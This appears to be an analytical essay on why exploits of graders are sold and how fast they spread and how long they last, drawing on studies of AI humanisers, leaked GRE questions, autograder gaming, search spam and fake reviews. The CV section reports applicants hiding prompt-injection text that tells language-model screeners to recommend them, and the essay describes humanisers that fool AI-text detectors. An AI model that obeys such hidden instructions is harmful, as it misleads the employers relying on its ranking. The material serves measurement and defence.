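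Foltýnek and Newton left out sponsored videos, but sponsorship isn't always easy to recognise, and viewers can mistake an advertisement for a free tip. In June 2026 The New York Times described a video in which a TikTok influencer demonstrates Grubby AI, a combined humaniser and autotyper. Hot Air (2026), an opinion blog, quotes the newspaper as saying that the video carried no advertising label, although the influencer had earlier called himself a paid partner of the product. One clip had almost half a million views. According to *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper also found that a marketer had invented a teaching assistant on TikTok to promote GPTZero, best known as an AI-text detector, to students.

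Humanisers are easy to use. The user pastes in a chatbot's text and gets a rewrite back, as Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* explains to teachers. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report, puts the price of premium tools at $10 to $20 a month. Many others are free, according to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025).

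The market is large, but nobody outside the firms knows its exact size. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper on detecting disguised AI text, examined 15 humanisers and three paraphrasing tools. It also reports that two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's store of custom chatbots were humanisers. Undetectable AI, one of the best-known firms, claims 22 million users, a figure that doesn't show how many are students or have ever paid. Starting such a business is evidently not difficult. A medical professor whose name was on the registration of an autotyper called Typeflo told The New York Times that his teenage son had developed and marketed it.

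At least one of these products works very well against some detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce three AI versions of each of 642 published research abstracts, then ran these versions through Undetectable AI. For abstracts from 2023–2025, this raised the share of AI versions that the detector Pangram missed from 13.5% to 96.6%, and the share that its competitor GPTZero missed from 38.4% to 96.1%. A user who knows nothing about detectors can buy that result with a subscription. However, the study tested abstracts, not student essays, and didn't check whether the treated texts kept their meaning. A human marker might well find them worse, because the average text grew from 180 to 229 words and the vocabulary became less varied. The study also didn't test Turnitin's detector, which the company had updated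 in August 2025 to recognise the leading humanisers.

Some firms sell to both sides. Grammarly offers teachers a tool that checks how a document was written, and offers students one that humanises text and replaces phrases that might trigger a detector. GPTZero, which started as a detector, can also write a whole paper with citations. The head of education at Grammarly's parent company called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

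Detectors sometimes flag honest work, and The New York Times reports that honest students also pay for premium tools to scan an essay and rewrite the suspicious passages before handing it in. A student who pays to remove a false alarm from their own writing is correcting the grader's mistake, not exploiting the grader. Someone who had a chatbot write the essay pays the same firm the same fee, so sales of humanisers don't measure how many people use them to cheat.

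### Why sell an exploit that works?

Anyone who sells a working exploit creates competitors and makes the grader's owner more likely to notice, so it would seem wiser to keep quiet and use it. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio raised this puzzle about stolen bank and credit-card details that criminals offered for sale in online chat channels. They wondered why anybody would sell something supposedly worth $2,000 for 50 cents.

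A simple sum shows when selling an exploit makes sense. Suppose that its finder can earn u dollars a month by using it, and that it will last T months if nobody else learns of it. Selling it to n people for a fee of f dollars each shortens its life to T′ months. The finder then earns:

by keeping it secret: uT

by selling it: uT′ + nf

Selling an exploit to n buyers for a fee f each earns more than keeping it private when nf > u(T − T′), where u is the monthly income from private use, and T and T′ are the months the exploit lasts without and with a sale. If the exploit earns its finder $500 a month and a sale would cut its life from twelve months to four, the finder loses $4,000 and needs more than 40 buyers at $100 each to come out ahead. The usual explanations for why people sell exploits each concern a different part of this calculation.

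One explanation is that the finder has little use for the exploit, so u is small. This fits language tests very well. A tutor who already writes fluent English gains nothing from another high score, but every few months has a new class of pupils who would. It also fits the review trade, where a team with 80,000 accounts and no apps of its own can only make money from other people's apps. It is less convincing for search. Somebody who could push any page to the top could build a site and live on its sales, and every buyer of the method might become a rival for the same few top results, although one person can run only a limited number of sites.

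A search expert in that position would do better to sell a service than a course, because the customer gets the higher ranking without learning the method, so T′ falls less. The same applies to a humaniser, whose buyers see the rewritten text but not how the program produced it.

Steady fees are another reason to sell. A promotion team gets about $2 per review whether or not the app earns anything, and the developer bears the risk that Google will delete the reviews. Herley and Florêncio compare the trade in stolen data with the Klondike gold rush that began in 1897. More than 100,000 people set out for the gold fields, fewer than 4,000 found any gold, and a few hundred found enough to cover their costs. Seattle merchants sold the prospectors over $25 million in goods, about half the value of all the gold found.

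Another possible explanation is that people sell exploits that are about to stop working. When an exploit has only weeks left, T and T′ are nearly the same, and almost any fee is worth having. If this were common, paid courses would tend to lag behind what experts are doing. The explanation is plausible, and Herley and Florêncio suspect something similar of failed spammers, who may sell their services to people who haven't yet learned that spam is unprofitable. But it can't explain the review trade, where the interviewees had been selling much the same service for three years on average. For tests, reviews and humanisers, sellers' limited use for the exploits themselves and the steady fees seem enough to explain the selling. Expiring exploits are most likely to explain the sale of search courses, where the expert's own use is worth most, but testing this would require dating the methods those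 courses teach.

### When buyers can't tell good from bad

A buyer usually can't tell how well an exploit works or how long it will last, so the fee can't depend much on either, and a seller can charge as much for an exploit that never worked as for one that does.

Economists call this a market for lemons, after a paper by George Akerlof about used cars. Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. Buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so nobody pays $6,000. The same happens at any other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

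Herley and Florêncio argue that the chat channels for stolen data were such a market. Many sellers there were "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing, so buyers had to recover those losses through honest deals. In their example, a stolen card number costs $3.50 and yields $35 if it is genuine. A buyer who wants to double the money on average would accept a market in which 80% of the numbers are fake. The figures are illustrative, because none of the studies they drew on had observed a completed sale.

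Exploits differ from stolen cards and used cars in ways that affect this argument. A thousand candidates can recite the same template until a marker notices, whereas a stolen card is worth much less after somebody else has emptied the account. A lesson also costs almost nothing to copy, so sellers of good lessons needn't withdraw from the market as owners of good cars do. But the owner of a powerful exploit still loses u(T − T′) by selling it, while the owner of a worthless one loses nothing. The people with the best exploits therefore have the most reason to stay out of a market where buyers won't pay extra for quality. As with the card numbers, a low price also lets bad products survive, because a student who fears failing a course may well risk $10 on a humaniser that probably doesn't work.

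Some sellers of humanising services resemble those Herley and Florêncio describe. Dawn's *Dubious AI detectors drive ‘pay-to-humanise’ scam* (2026) reports an investigation by the news agency AFP into three websites that claimed to detect AI text. All three labelled human writing as AI-generated, including passages from a Hungarian classic of 1916, and then charged to remove the supposed traces. One of them, JustDone AI, gave a human-written news report an AI score of 88% and asked up to $9.99 for a humanised version. Two of the sites seemed to work even without an internet connection, which suggests that they weren't analysing the text. JustDone replied that no detector is 100% accurate and that its free version may be less precise. When a writer for Search Engine Journal tested an article from 2014, a detector scored it 100% human, but the site still offered to humanise it.

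Buyers can partly check what they are sold. Someone who uses a humaniser can run the result through a detector before handing it in, as many of the YouTube videos recommend, though the school may use a different detector. Undetectable AI offers a money-back guarantee, which should cost the company more if the product is bad, but a refund may be little help to a student facing a misconduct hearing. App developers can count the reviews they paid for and see how many stay up. Buyers of lessons are least able to check, because an exam score doesn't show what the lesson added.

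Buyers are safest returning to a seller who has delivered before. Herley and Florêncio expect this to split a market into people with skills and reliable partners, who trade among themselves, and newcomers, who meet the cheats in the open channels. If the market for grader exploits works the same way, the courses and tools that anyone can buy are poor evidence of the best methods in use.

Advertisements are also a poor guide to the size of the market. The security firm Symantec found stolen card numbers advertised for a total of $163 million and estimated that the cards were potentially worth $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio assumed instead that a quarter of the numbers sold and that the buyers doubled their money. They got $82 million, and considered even that too high. The 86,718 members of the Facebook groups and the 6.4 million views on YouTube show interest, but are weak evidence of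 how many people used an exploit or profited from one. The 217,041 reviews on Google Play are much stronger evidence, because people had posted them and Google hadn't removed them.

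## How fast an exploit spreads

The speed at which an exploit spreads is the growth in the share of operators using it. Measuring it requires counts of both users and possible users on at least two dates, so a single count of fake reviews, however reliable, is not enough. Hardly anyone has all of these numbers. But researchers and reporters have published enough about leaked GRE questions and hidden text in CVs to put limits on how fast these exploits spread, and a model from marketing helps show how much the estimates depend on the missing figures.

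### Discovery and imitation

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published an equation for how households take up new products. It works for exploits too, at least as a first approximation. With F for the share of operators who already use the exploit:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side of the equation is the speed at which the exploit spreads. On the right, 1 − F is the share of people who haven't started using it. In each unit of time, a fraction p of them discover the exploit independently. A further fraction qF learn it from people who already use it, and this fraction grows as the number of users grows.

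Suppose 10,000 pupils face the same grader, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 per month. At first nobody knows the trick, and pupils discover it at a rate of 100 a month. Once 10% of them use it, the speed is (0.01 + 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.054, or 540 new users a month, of whom 90 found the trick themselves and 450 learned it from someone else. Growth is fastest just before the halfway point, at about 1,300 new users a month. The time until half the pupils use the trick is:

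t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

This comes to a little under eight months. If the pupils never talked to each other, q would be zero and the same trick would take almost six years to reach half of them.

If the trick were ten times harder to discover, so that p in the formula was 0.001, half the pupils would be using it after about 12.4 months, a delay of less than five months. Halving q, the rate at which users pass the trick on, would delay it by about as much, to about 12.7 months. The rarity of discoveries has little effect once a few of them have started the copying.

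These monthly values are invented. Typical estimates for consumer products are about 0.03 and 0.38 per year, at which a product would take six or seven years to reach half of its eventual buyers. The equation also assumes that the population is fixed, nobody gives the product up and everyone eventually adopts it. These assumptions all fail for exploits, because pupils leave school, users get caught and owners change their graders.

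### Why a rising count isn't enough

The number of people using an exploit can rise even if nobody is copying anyone else. Suppose that 10% of operators use an exploit six months after its first use. That could happen with no copying, if p is about 0.018 per month and q = 0. It could also happen with p = 0.005 and q = 0.365, in which case most users learned from somebody else. Both explanations fit the six-month count, but after a year 19% of operators would use the exploit in the first case and 53% in the second.

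More counts would help only if p and q stay constant, and they often don't. A newspaper story or an exam deadline can make many people look for a shortcut in the same month, which steepens the curve even if none of them speak to each other. Viewers of a popular video learn the trick from someone else, but the size of the audience needn't depend on how many people already use the trick. Fitting the equation to the resulting curve would therefore count those viewers under p and overestimate independent discovery. The number of users can also rise just because the grader is scoring more people, while the share using the exploit stays flat or falls.

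The way each person arrived at the exploit is better evidence of whether they copied it or found it themselves. If two essays contain the same grammatical mistake in the same stock sentence, their writers almost certainly had a common source. Several failed attempts before a successful one suggest that the person worked it out.

Programming courses can supply evidence of this second sort because the grading software often keeps every draft. In *Smart Like a Fox*, Kratzke examined the drafts from two first-semester Java courses at a German university in the winter of 2018–19, in which 192 students submitted 3,344 programs. Software marked each program by running it on test inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Kratzke read 570 submissions, most of them selected because something looked odd, such as a sudden jump to full marks, and found 105 tricks. Kratzke estimated that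 about 15% of the students took advantage of being marked only by a machine.

Most of the tricks were simple. In 66 of the 105 cases, the program listed the right answers to the known tests and would have failed on anything else. A stuck student who can see what the tests expect can think of that without a tutor. Another 31 programs got the right answers but avoided the technique the exercise was supposed to teach. Only eight attacked the grading software, which takes some knowledge of how it works.

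The timing also looks more like discovery than imitation. Kratzke found the answer-listing trick in 4 of 72 sampled submissions in the first week of the course, 15 of 53 in the second and 1 of 38 in the last. A trick that spread mainly by word of mouth should start slowly and build up, but this one appeared almost immediately and then faded.

There are other explanations for the pattern. The students could work together and met in weekly laboratory sessions, so a trick could have spread through a group of 18 in an afternoon. Kratzke also added checks when new tricks turned up, the students became better programmers, and some dropped out. Kratzke warns against drawing any quantitative conclusions from the samples, which should probably apply to the 15% as well. But one draft is hard to explain as imitation. A student made the program print the settings of the computer it was running on, which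 did nothing for the exercise, and removed the line before the final version. This looks like someone exploring the grader, and it first made Kratzke suspicious.

Students in a course like this therefore seem able to discover the easy tricks independently. A preprint of Kratzke's study, posted to a programming forum on Reddit, then got more than 40,000 views in a single day, about two hundred times the number of students in the courses. Probably few of those readers had a grader to try the tricks on, but they could learn them from the preprint instead of discovering them.

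### Leaked questions from the GRE

People can't work out next week's exam questions on their own. Someone has to take the exam first and pass the questions on, so how fast this exploit spreads depends almost entirely on q.

ETS introduced a computer version of the GRE in November 1993. The program picked each candidate's questions from a pool, according to how well the candidate was doing. The test ran almost every day, so the same questions kept reappearing. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* recounts from court documents that two ETS test developers warned in writing, a year before the launch, that candidates might memorise parts of the pool and combine what they remembered. ETS still used one pool from the launch until September 1994, and a second for the next three months.

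In December 1994 Kaplan, the largest American test-preparation firm, told ETS that it had rebuilt much of the GRE. It had sent about 20 employees to take the test over several weeks, according to Deseret News. Each took it once and tried to remember as many questions as possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that together they recovered 70% to 80% of the questions. Kaplan's GRE director said the company hadn't assigned anyone a particular part to memorise because it wanted to imitate what a few friends could do by talking to each other.

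The result is less surprising than it sounds. If every test were a random draw from the pool, and each person brought back 7% of the pool, 20 people would recover:

1 − (1 − 0.07)²⁰ ≈ 0.77

FairTest mentions a list of about 200 questions, some of them incomplete, which suggests a pool of around 270. With a pool that size, each employee had to remember about 19. The draws weren't really random. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, later testified that the tests Kaplan's employees took had overlapped heavily. When tests overlap, the rarer questions take longer to collect, but the common ones are more useful because the next candidate will probably get them too. Cole conceded that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

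Kaplan's experiment showed how quickly people could collect questions, but it didn't measure how many candidates were doing so. ETS had no evidence that anybody had cheated this way, and Cole pointed out that coaching firms had commercial reasons to want the computer test gone. But Kaplan said it began the experiment after clients had told it they'd heard that lists of questions were available. If so, rumours of the exploit were circulating within thirteen months of the launch.

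The exploit showed up in national averages several years later. ETS began an investigation in 2001 because verbal scores from China had suddenly risen, according to *A D-Minus for Computer Exams* (2002). Deans of American graduate schools had also complained that some applicants' English was much worse than their scores suggested. ETS found Chinese- and Korean-language websites where candidates posted questions they had memorised, sometimes with answers. In August 2002 it announced that China, Taiwan and South Korea would return to a paper test, with new questions each time.

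Wheeler (2002), in *ETS Says GRE Scores From China, South Korea, and Taiwan Are Suspect*, reports that average scores rose towards the end of ETS's use of each question pool, by as much as 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea and Taiwan, on a scale from 200 to 800. Presumably the lists of questions grew as more people took the test, then became useless when ETS changed the pool. Part of the rise therefore reflects how fast the questions accumulated, since the same people could have been visiting the same sites all along and finding more there each week.

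ETS said it didn't know how many people used leaked questions, but the averages also imply a minimum. A candidate can gain at most 600 points on this scale. If leaked questions caused the whole 100-point rise, at least a sixth of the Chinese candidates must have benefited by the end of a cycle, even if each went from the lowest possible score to the highest. If each gained a more realistic 200 points, the minimum would be half. In the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*, a Chinese candidate, Lu Jie, said that most people studied for themselves and the share of cheats was "not especially big". That may have been true of the people Lu knew, but it would be difficult for a small minority to raise the average that much.

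It is unclear how long the exploit took to get from its first use to that share. The paper test ended around 1999, about three years before the announcement in August 2002. If the sharing began only after the paper test ended, it took at most about two years to show up in national averages. It could have taken much less, or the sites could have been older. According to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, ETS refused to say when the answers had appeared online or when it had noticed the scores rising. The eight years between Kaplan's experiment and the announcement don't measure the speed either, because Kaplan never published its list and nothing links the list to the Chinese and Korean sites, whose users could have had the idea themselves.

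ETS checked scores in about 40 countries and saw a suspicious rise only in places where many candidates read Chinese or Korean, although the sites were open to anyone. A critic of the tests told CBS News that it was only a matter of time before Americans found the sites. Students seem to have run the Chinese sites without charging, so language was probably a bigger obstacle than price.

Candidates later began passing on questions the same day. Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test* (2005) reported that by October 2005, people who had finished the exam were posting questions for those in other time zones. Reuters (2011) described a well-organised version, in which Chinese students who had travelled abroad for the computer test reported what they remembered in online chatrooms. Volunteers divided up the work, asking morning candidates in Asia to post the first three questions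 for those sitting the test in the afternoon. By the end of the day they had published an edited list with answers. Some organisers told users to make five deliberate mistakes so that their scores wouldn't reveal the cheating.

A question could now reach a stranger on another continent within hours, though this doesn't show how fast the exploit itself spread. By 2011 Chinese candidates had been sharing questions online for about a decade, and teachers in some preparation schools were openly recommending the computer test abroad.

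### Hidden text in CVs

An applicant can put text in a CV that software will read but a person won't see. Some of this text lists skills, and some tells a language model to recommend the applicant. A few researchers have also tried putting such instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers. Website owners used the same basic method 25 years ago, when they put white text on a white background to influence search engines (Walsh, 2026, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*).

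Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of CVs that used this exploit over time, using 196,682 CVs from the recruitment-software firm hireEZ. Their study, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, was written for the USENIX Security conference by researchers at Duke and other universities. One set of CVs came from employers' application systems and covered July 2019 to December 2025. The other came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025.

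Their main detector first looked for text that a reader couldn't see, then used a language model to judge whether somebody had probably hidden it on purpose. The second step matters because document templates and conversion software also leave invisible text behind. A slower detector compared a picture of each page with the text extracted from it. Of the 62,029 CVs that both detectors could process, both flagged 517. The researchers checked 100 of those by hand, and all were real cases. Of 100 CVs that only the main detector had flagged, 60 were real cases.

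Zhang and colleagues ran their main detector on every CV and found hidden text in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound, though about 14% of the detector's hits are probably false alarms, and without those the figure is roughly 0.9%. They also checked 100 of the CVs that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among the passed CVs, and at 3% the detectors would have missed more cases than they found.

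The share has fallen since 2024 in both series, which is more surprising than its level. In the longer series, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the shorter series, it went from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

Duke's own summary, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), instead reports that the number of doctored CVs rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, and quotes one of the researchers on "how quickly the tactic is spreading". The sevenfold rise in the count and the one-third fall in the share can both be true if the total number of CVs grew about tenfold. Recruiters had many more doctored CVs to deal with, but each applicant had become less likely to send one, so the exploit was declining by the definition of spread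 speed used here.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the jump in 2024 was caused by publicity about prompt injection, which means slipping unwanted text into what a language model reads. But more than 90% of the hidden text consisted of skills and other job-related content, not instructions to a model. In the recent series, explicit instructions appeared in only about one CV in 900. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, so they didn't need news about chatbots to learn how. Publicity may still have reminded people that software was screening their CVs.

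Some applicants may have sent hidden text without knowing it. Kingery notes that they could have used templates that already contained it, and an executive at the staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that recruiters or CV-sending services might be adding it. A popular template could then raise the share quickly even if only one person knew the trick. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the share later fell because applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the trick. It may also have fallen because AI tools were producing many more ordinary applications, so the doctored ones made up less of the total.

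### From 1% to 41%

Other estimates of the practice vary widely. The hiring platform Greenhouse found tricks in 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a reprint of a New York Times report. ManpowerGroup detected hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, or 10% of those it scanned with AI. In November 2025, Greenhouse reported in *An AI Trust Crisis* that 41% of American job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters.

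| Figures from | Who or what they cover | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 CVs, 2019–2025 | about 1% |
| Greenhouse, in The Star | CVs it reviewed, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | CVs it scanned with AI | about 10% |
| Greenhouse's survey | 1,200 US job seekers, 2025 | 41% |

ManpowerGroup's figure is the easier one to reconcile with the others. *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) reports that the executive who supplied it also said the share across all the company's CVs was probably a single-digit percentage. The scanned CVs may have come from fields where the trick is more common. The company may also count any hidden text, including accidents. In the hireEZ data, about 2% of CVs contained text that looked hidden, and counting only text judged deliberate roughly halved that share. So a looser definition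 can explain a twofold difference but not a tenfold one.

The survey counts people, while the other figures count documents. Someone who tried hidden text once and then sent forty normal applications is a user in the survey but adds only one doctored CV to the total. If every user did this, 41% of job seekers could have used hidden text while only 1% of CVs contained it. This seems unlikely, because someone who takes the trouble to doctor a CV will usually send it more than once. Detectors also miss some cases, but they would have to miss nearly all of them to explain the difference.

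The most likely explanation is that many respondents understood the question differently. Someone who had copied phrases from the job advert into the visible text of a CV could easily have said yes to a question about getting past AI filters. *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025) reports a share of 65% among people in IT, which is hard to believe when Greenhouse itself found tricks in 1% of CVs. Greenhouse also sells hiring software, so it stands to gain from a crisis of trust.

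In the survey, 22% of hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding instructions in a CV, which fits the lower estimates well. If 1% of CVs contain hidden text, a manager who closely inspects 25 of them also has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of finding at least one. Real managers see more CVs than that and inspect most of them less closely, so the match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a fairly rare exploit can seem common to the people looking for it. That may be why recruiters told The New York Times that the trick had taken off in 2025, when its share at hireEZ was falling.

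### What sets the speed

The GRE sites and the CV trick were both free, easy to explain and open to anyone with an internet connection. The GRE sites reached at least a sixth of the candidates in a large country, but use of the CV trick has apparently never risen far above 1%, except in ManpowerGroup's figure. The difference seems to come mainly from what users gained and how clearly they could see it.

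Exam candidates could recognise a question they had memorised, but applicants who hide text in a CV usually never learn how the software ranked it. The Star reported that one graduate got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. Stories like this persuade others, but the second batch went to different employers at a different time, which may explain some of the change. Tom Oliver, another applicant, picked up the idea from TikTok in July 2025 and added hidden text to his CV at once. He didn't get the job he applied for, and the recruiter found the text. A recruiter in North Carolina said she catches candidates doing this almost weekly and rejects all of them.

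The benefit of an exploit can also shrink as more people use it. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes experiments in which hidden self-promotion raised an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them used it, but stopped helping once it became widespread. The Bass equation holds q constant, so each user is as persuasive as the last. In this case q would fall as F rises, because later users have less success to talk about. With leaked questions, the benefit grew for a while, since every new contributor made the list more complete.

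How hard an exploit is to discover matters less than any of these factors, unless people hardly communicate or the exploit is as obvious as listing the known answers in a programming exercise, which took Kratzke's students about two weeks.

Information about exploits travels faster than it used to. Kaplan's team took weeks to assemble a list in 1994, though it wasn't trying to hurry, and by 2011 volunteers were publishing one the same day. A video can now show a trick to hundreds of thousands of people who have never met anyone using it. But if anything, the evidence suggests that the share of people who use an exploit was larger in the past. The GRE sites won over a large part of their market around 2001, when there was almost no social media. Hidden text in CVs was publicized on TikTok and Reddit and constantly covered in the press, yet in the longer hireEZ series its share at the end of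 2025 was no higher than it had been before ChatGPT existed.

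## How long an exploit keeps working

Applicants were hiding keywords in CVs in 2019 and still doing it at the end of 2025, so the technique has lasted at least six years. A single doctored CV matters only until the employer fills the job, which may take a few weeks. The employer probably cares instead about how long the software's ranking will keep separating good applicants from bad ones.

People often mix up three durations. A placement lasts from the day an operator makes it until the grader's owner removes it or stops counting it. The technique lasts as long as new placements still raise scores. The scores stay informative as long as a high score is a reasonable sign of what the grader is meant to measure, and coaching can make them less informative over several years even when no single trick stands out.

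A short life for placements doesn't imply a short life for the technique. If operators add a placements a day and each lasts L days on average, the number standing at any time settles at:

placements standing = a × L

If spammers post ten pages a day and each page lasts 20 days, 200 spam pages are up at any time. If the search engine's owner cuts that lifespan to ten days and the spammers start posting 20 pages a day, searchers see as much spam as before. The spammers have to work harder, which may eventually drive some of them out, but the average lifespan of a page wouldn't show this.

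### Half-lives and averages

Most studies of placements report an average life, which readers can convert into a half-life only under a particular assumption. Suppose the owner removes a constant fraction r of the surviving placements each day. With S(t) for the share that survive for t days:

S(t) = e^(−rt)

mean life = 1/r

half-life = ln 2 / r = ln 2 × mean life

The half-life is roughly 70% of the mean life, since ln 2 is about 0.69. If 2% of the remaining placements are removed each day, placements last 50 days on average, and half are gone after about 35.

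Placements seldom disappear at a constant rate. If they did, a fake review that has been up for a year would be as likely to disappear tomorrow as one posted this morning. Owners often remove placements in batches, and the crude ones tend to go early, leaving those that are hard to detect.

The assumption that exploits are removed at a constant rate can be far wrong. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) examined extensions that broke the rules of Google's browser extension store. Breaking those rules isn't the same as exploiting a grader, but Google, like a grader's owner, has to find and remove violations. Of the extensions that Google eventually removed, 13% had lasted less than a month. If Google had kept removing 13% of the remainder every month, only 19% would have lasted a year. In fact 59% did, and 23 extensions lasted more than a decade.

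Those figures leave out extensions that were still on sale when the researchers stopped looking. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the researchers know only that the extension lasted at least that long. *Did I Vet You Before?* includes them in a separate survival analysis, a method that uses this partial information. *Investigating the abuse of search engines to promote illicit online pharmacies* (2011) used the same method on hacked websites that redirected people from search results to unlicensed pharmacies. The median site did this for 47 days, and 16% were still infected when the study ended. Calculating the mean would require guessing how long that 16% stayed infected. If infections were removed at a constant rate, a median of 47 days would imply a mean of 68, but a few sites that stayed infected for years would make the mean much longer.

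### Search spam for counterfeit goods

Sellers of fake designer goods used hacked websites in a similar way. They added pages to other people's sites that looked to a search engine like pages about a brand, and sent people who clicked on the result to a shop selling counterfeits. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) tracked this trade from November 2013 to July 2014. Every day they ran 1,600 Google searches for luxury brands and other popular goods and checked the top 100 results for each. Counting repeat appearances of the same page, they found 2.7 million spam results, which led through about 27,000 websites to 7,484 shops. Software trained on hand-labelled pages attributed 58% of the results to 52 campaigns, each probably run by one group.

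Google sometimes labelled a search result to warn that the site might be hacked. Wang and colleagues found 1,282 sites with this label, but 588 of them already had it when they first appeared in the data. The other 694 had been sending shoppers to counterfeiters for an average of 13 to 32 days before Google labelled them. The average is a range because a site could drop out of the results for a while and come back with a label. The lower figure runs to the day the researchers last saw the site without the label, and the higher figure runs to the day they first saw it with one.

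So operators had two to four weeks of unlabelled traffic from the sites that Google caught. Only 2.5% of the spam results carried the label, so this range is not the average life of a placement. Google usually labelled only a site's home page, while the spam was on other pages. Labelling every spam result on the same sites would have raised the share to only 3.7%. Google may have pushed many more pages down the rankings without labelling them, and shoppers could still click on labelled results.

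The brands had a different weapon. Firms acting for them went to court and seized the shops' web addresses, replacing each shop with a legal notice. Operators often had spare addresses ready and sent the traffic there instead. If a shop lasts L days before a seizure and the operator needs R days to replace it, the share of time it spends in business is:

L / (L + R)

Wang and colleagues report separate figures for the law firm Greer, Burns & Crain and a company called SMGPA. The shares below use the midpoint of each range for L.

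| | Greer, Burns & Crain | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Average life before seizure, L | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
| Average time to replacement, R | 7 days | 15 days |
| Share of time in business | about 90% | about 78% |
| Shops seized | 214 | 76 |
| Seized shops that operators replaced | 130 | 57 |

A shop pursued by Greer, Burns & Crain was therefore closed for about one week in ten. Seizing each address twice as fast, after 31 or 32 days, would still have left the shop open 82% of the time. To keep it closed half the time, the firm would have had to seize each new address within a week. That was hardly practical, because a new address cost a few dollars and the legal process to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much. The firms spread this cost by seizing hundreds or thousands of addresses at once, usually with months between rounds for any one brand.

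The 90% and 78% apply only to shops that operators replaced. The researchers saw no replacement for 84 of the 214 shops and 19 of the 76, and if these closed for good, seizure hurt their owners much more than the formula suggests. But the firms seized only 290 of the 7,484 shops, or 3.9%, so most shops lost no time to seizure. Some operators also moved before their shops were seized. One counterfeit Chanel shop had changed its address by the time a seizure notice appeared at the old one in July 2014, so its R is zero.

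More importantly, seizing a shop did not change how Google graded pages, so the hacked pages kept their places in its results. The operator only had to point them at a new shop, which one campaign did within 24 hours. The same search placements could therefore last longer than several of the shops.

Some evidence suggests that losing search rankings hurt more. In mid-December 2013 a large campaign that the researchers called KEY abruptly lost most of its places in the top 100, and about half of its remaining results carried the hacking label. Orders at its shops slowed soon afterwards, and the shops then stopped processing them. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the operators had given up, but the timing suggests that the shops depended on their rankings. Removing a campaign from the top results wasn't always enough, though. Another campaign, MOONKIS,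 almost disappeared from the top ten for most of March 2014 and still had steady orders, apparently because it kept hundreds of places further down.

The technique of using hacked sites for search spam outlasted individual campaigns. Wang and colleagues defined a campaign's peak as the shortest period containing at least 60% of its spam results, and the average peak lasted 51 days. But when KEY faded, other campaigns were still filling searches for the same headphones with counterfeits. The pharmacy study had described much the same use of hacked sites in 2011, and Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, followed it across more than 5 million search results. Operators may have been under little pressure to change. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), in *Juice*, infiltrated a network of hacked sites used for search spam and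 found that it was fairly small and that its membership changed little, unlike the networks that send spam email. They took this as a sign that hardly anyone was trying to shut it down.

How much the spam damaged the rankings depended on what people searched for. On the worst day for Moncler, a brand of expensive jackets, 40% of the top ten results led to counterfeiters. Over the same months, the figure for the golf category never reached 0.4%. A single date on which the search engine's results "stopped being informative" therefore wouldn't mean much.

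### Reviews bought through Facebook

A fake review can lose its effect long before it is removed. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund, sometimes with a few extra dollars. Research assistants joined the groups and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales ranks.

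The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, rising by about seven. The average rating of each week's reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, started to fall after two weeks, and was nearly back to its old level within about a month. The gains in the products' sales ranks and positions in Amazon's search results lasted longer, and both were still much better than before after more than four weeks.

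Amazon deleted about a third of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. By then the rise in ratings was long gone, so the deletions can't have ended it. Part of the explanation is that the weekly average falls when fewer paid reviews come in. Honest reviews also dilute the paid ones. Suppose a product has 45 reviews averaging 4.4 stars and its seller buys 20 five-star reviews, which raises the average to 4.58. If later customers give it 4.0 stars on average, 30 more reviews bring the average back to 4.4, even if Amazon deletes none of the fake ones. At seven reviews a week, that takes just over four weeks.

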